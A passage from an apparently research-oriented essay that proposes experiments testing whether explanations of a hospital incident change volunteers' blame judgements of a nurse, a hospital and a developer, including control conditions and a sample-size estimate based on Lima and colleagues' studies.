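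That last result would be unsurprising if the account simply pointed volunteers to the decisive page. Giving another group the same facts as a plain list of dated entries would test whether the explanation itself helps. If the list worked as well, the benefit would come from the facts, and the hospital would not need to write a narrative. Two more groups could receive identical words, one as speech and the other as text, to show whether a voice makes a difference.

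The blame people assign to the nurse is a second measure. The nurse did nothing wrong in either version, so any explanation that raises this blame has made the judgement worse. A third version, in which everyone followed the rules and the pneumonia was very hard to detect, would allow the same test for every party. It would also reveal explanations that make people more confident that somebody must be at fault. Volunteers should rate each party's blame separately as well as assigning percentages, so that researchers can tell whether opinion of a party changed or its percentage moved only because another party's did.

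Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. Ratings of the developer in Lima's experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an experiment would need about 400 people for each combination of explanation and version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point improvement in the difference between versions. Comparing two explanations across two versions would therefore take about 1,600 people. Lima and colleagues had between 68 and 196 people for each type of reason. The volunteers would also need time to read the file, and some of them should discuss the case in groups before answering, since real jurors don't decide alone.
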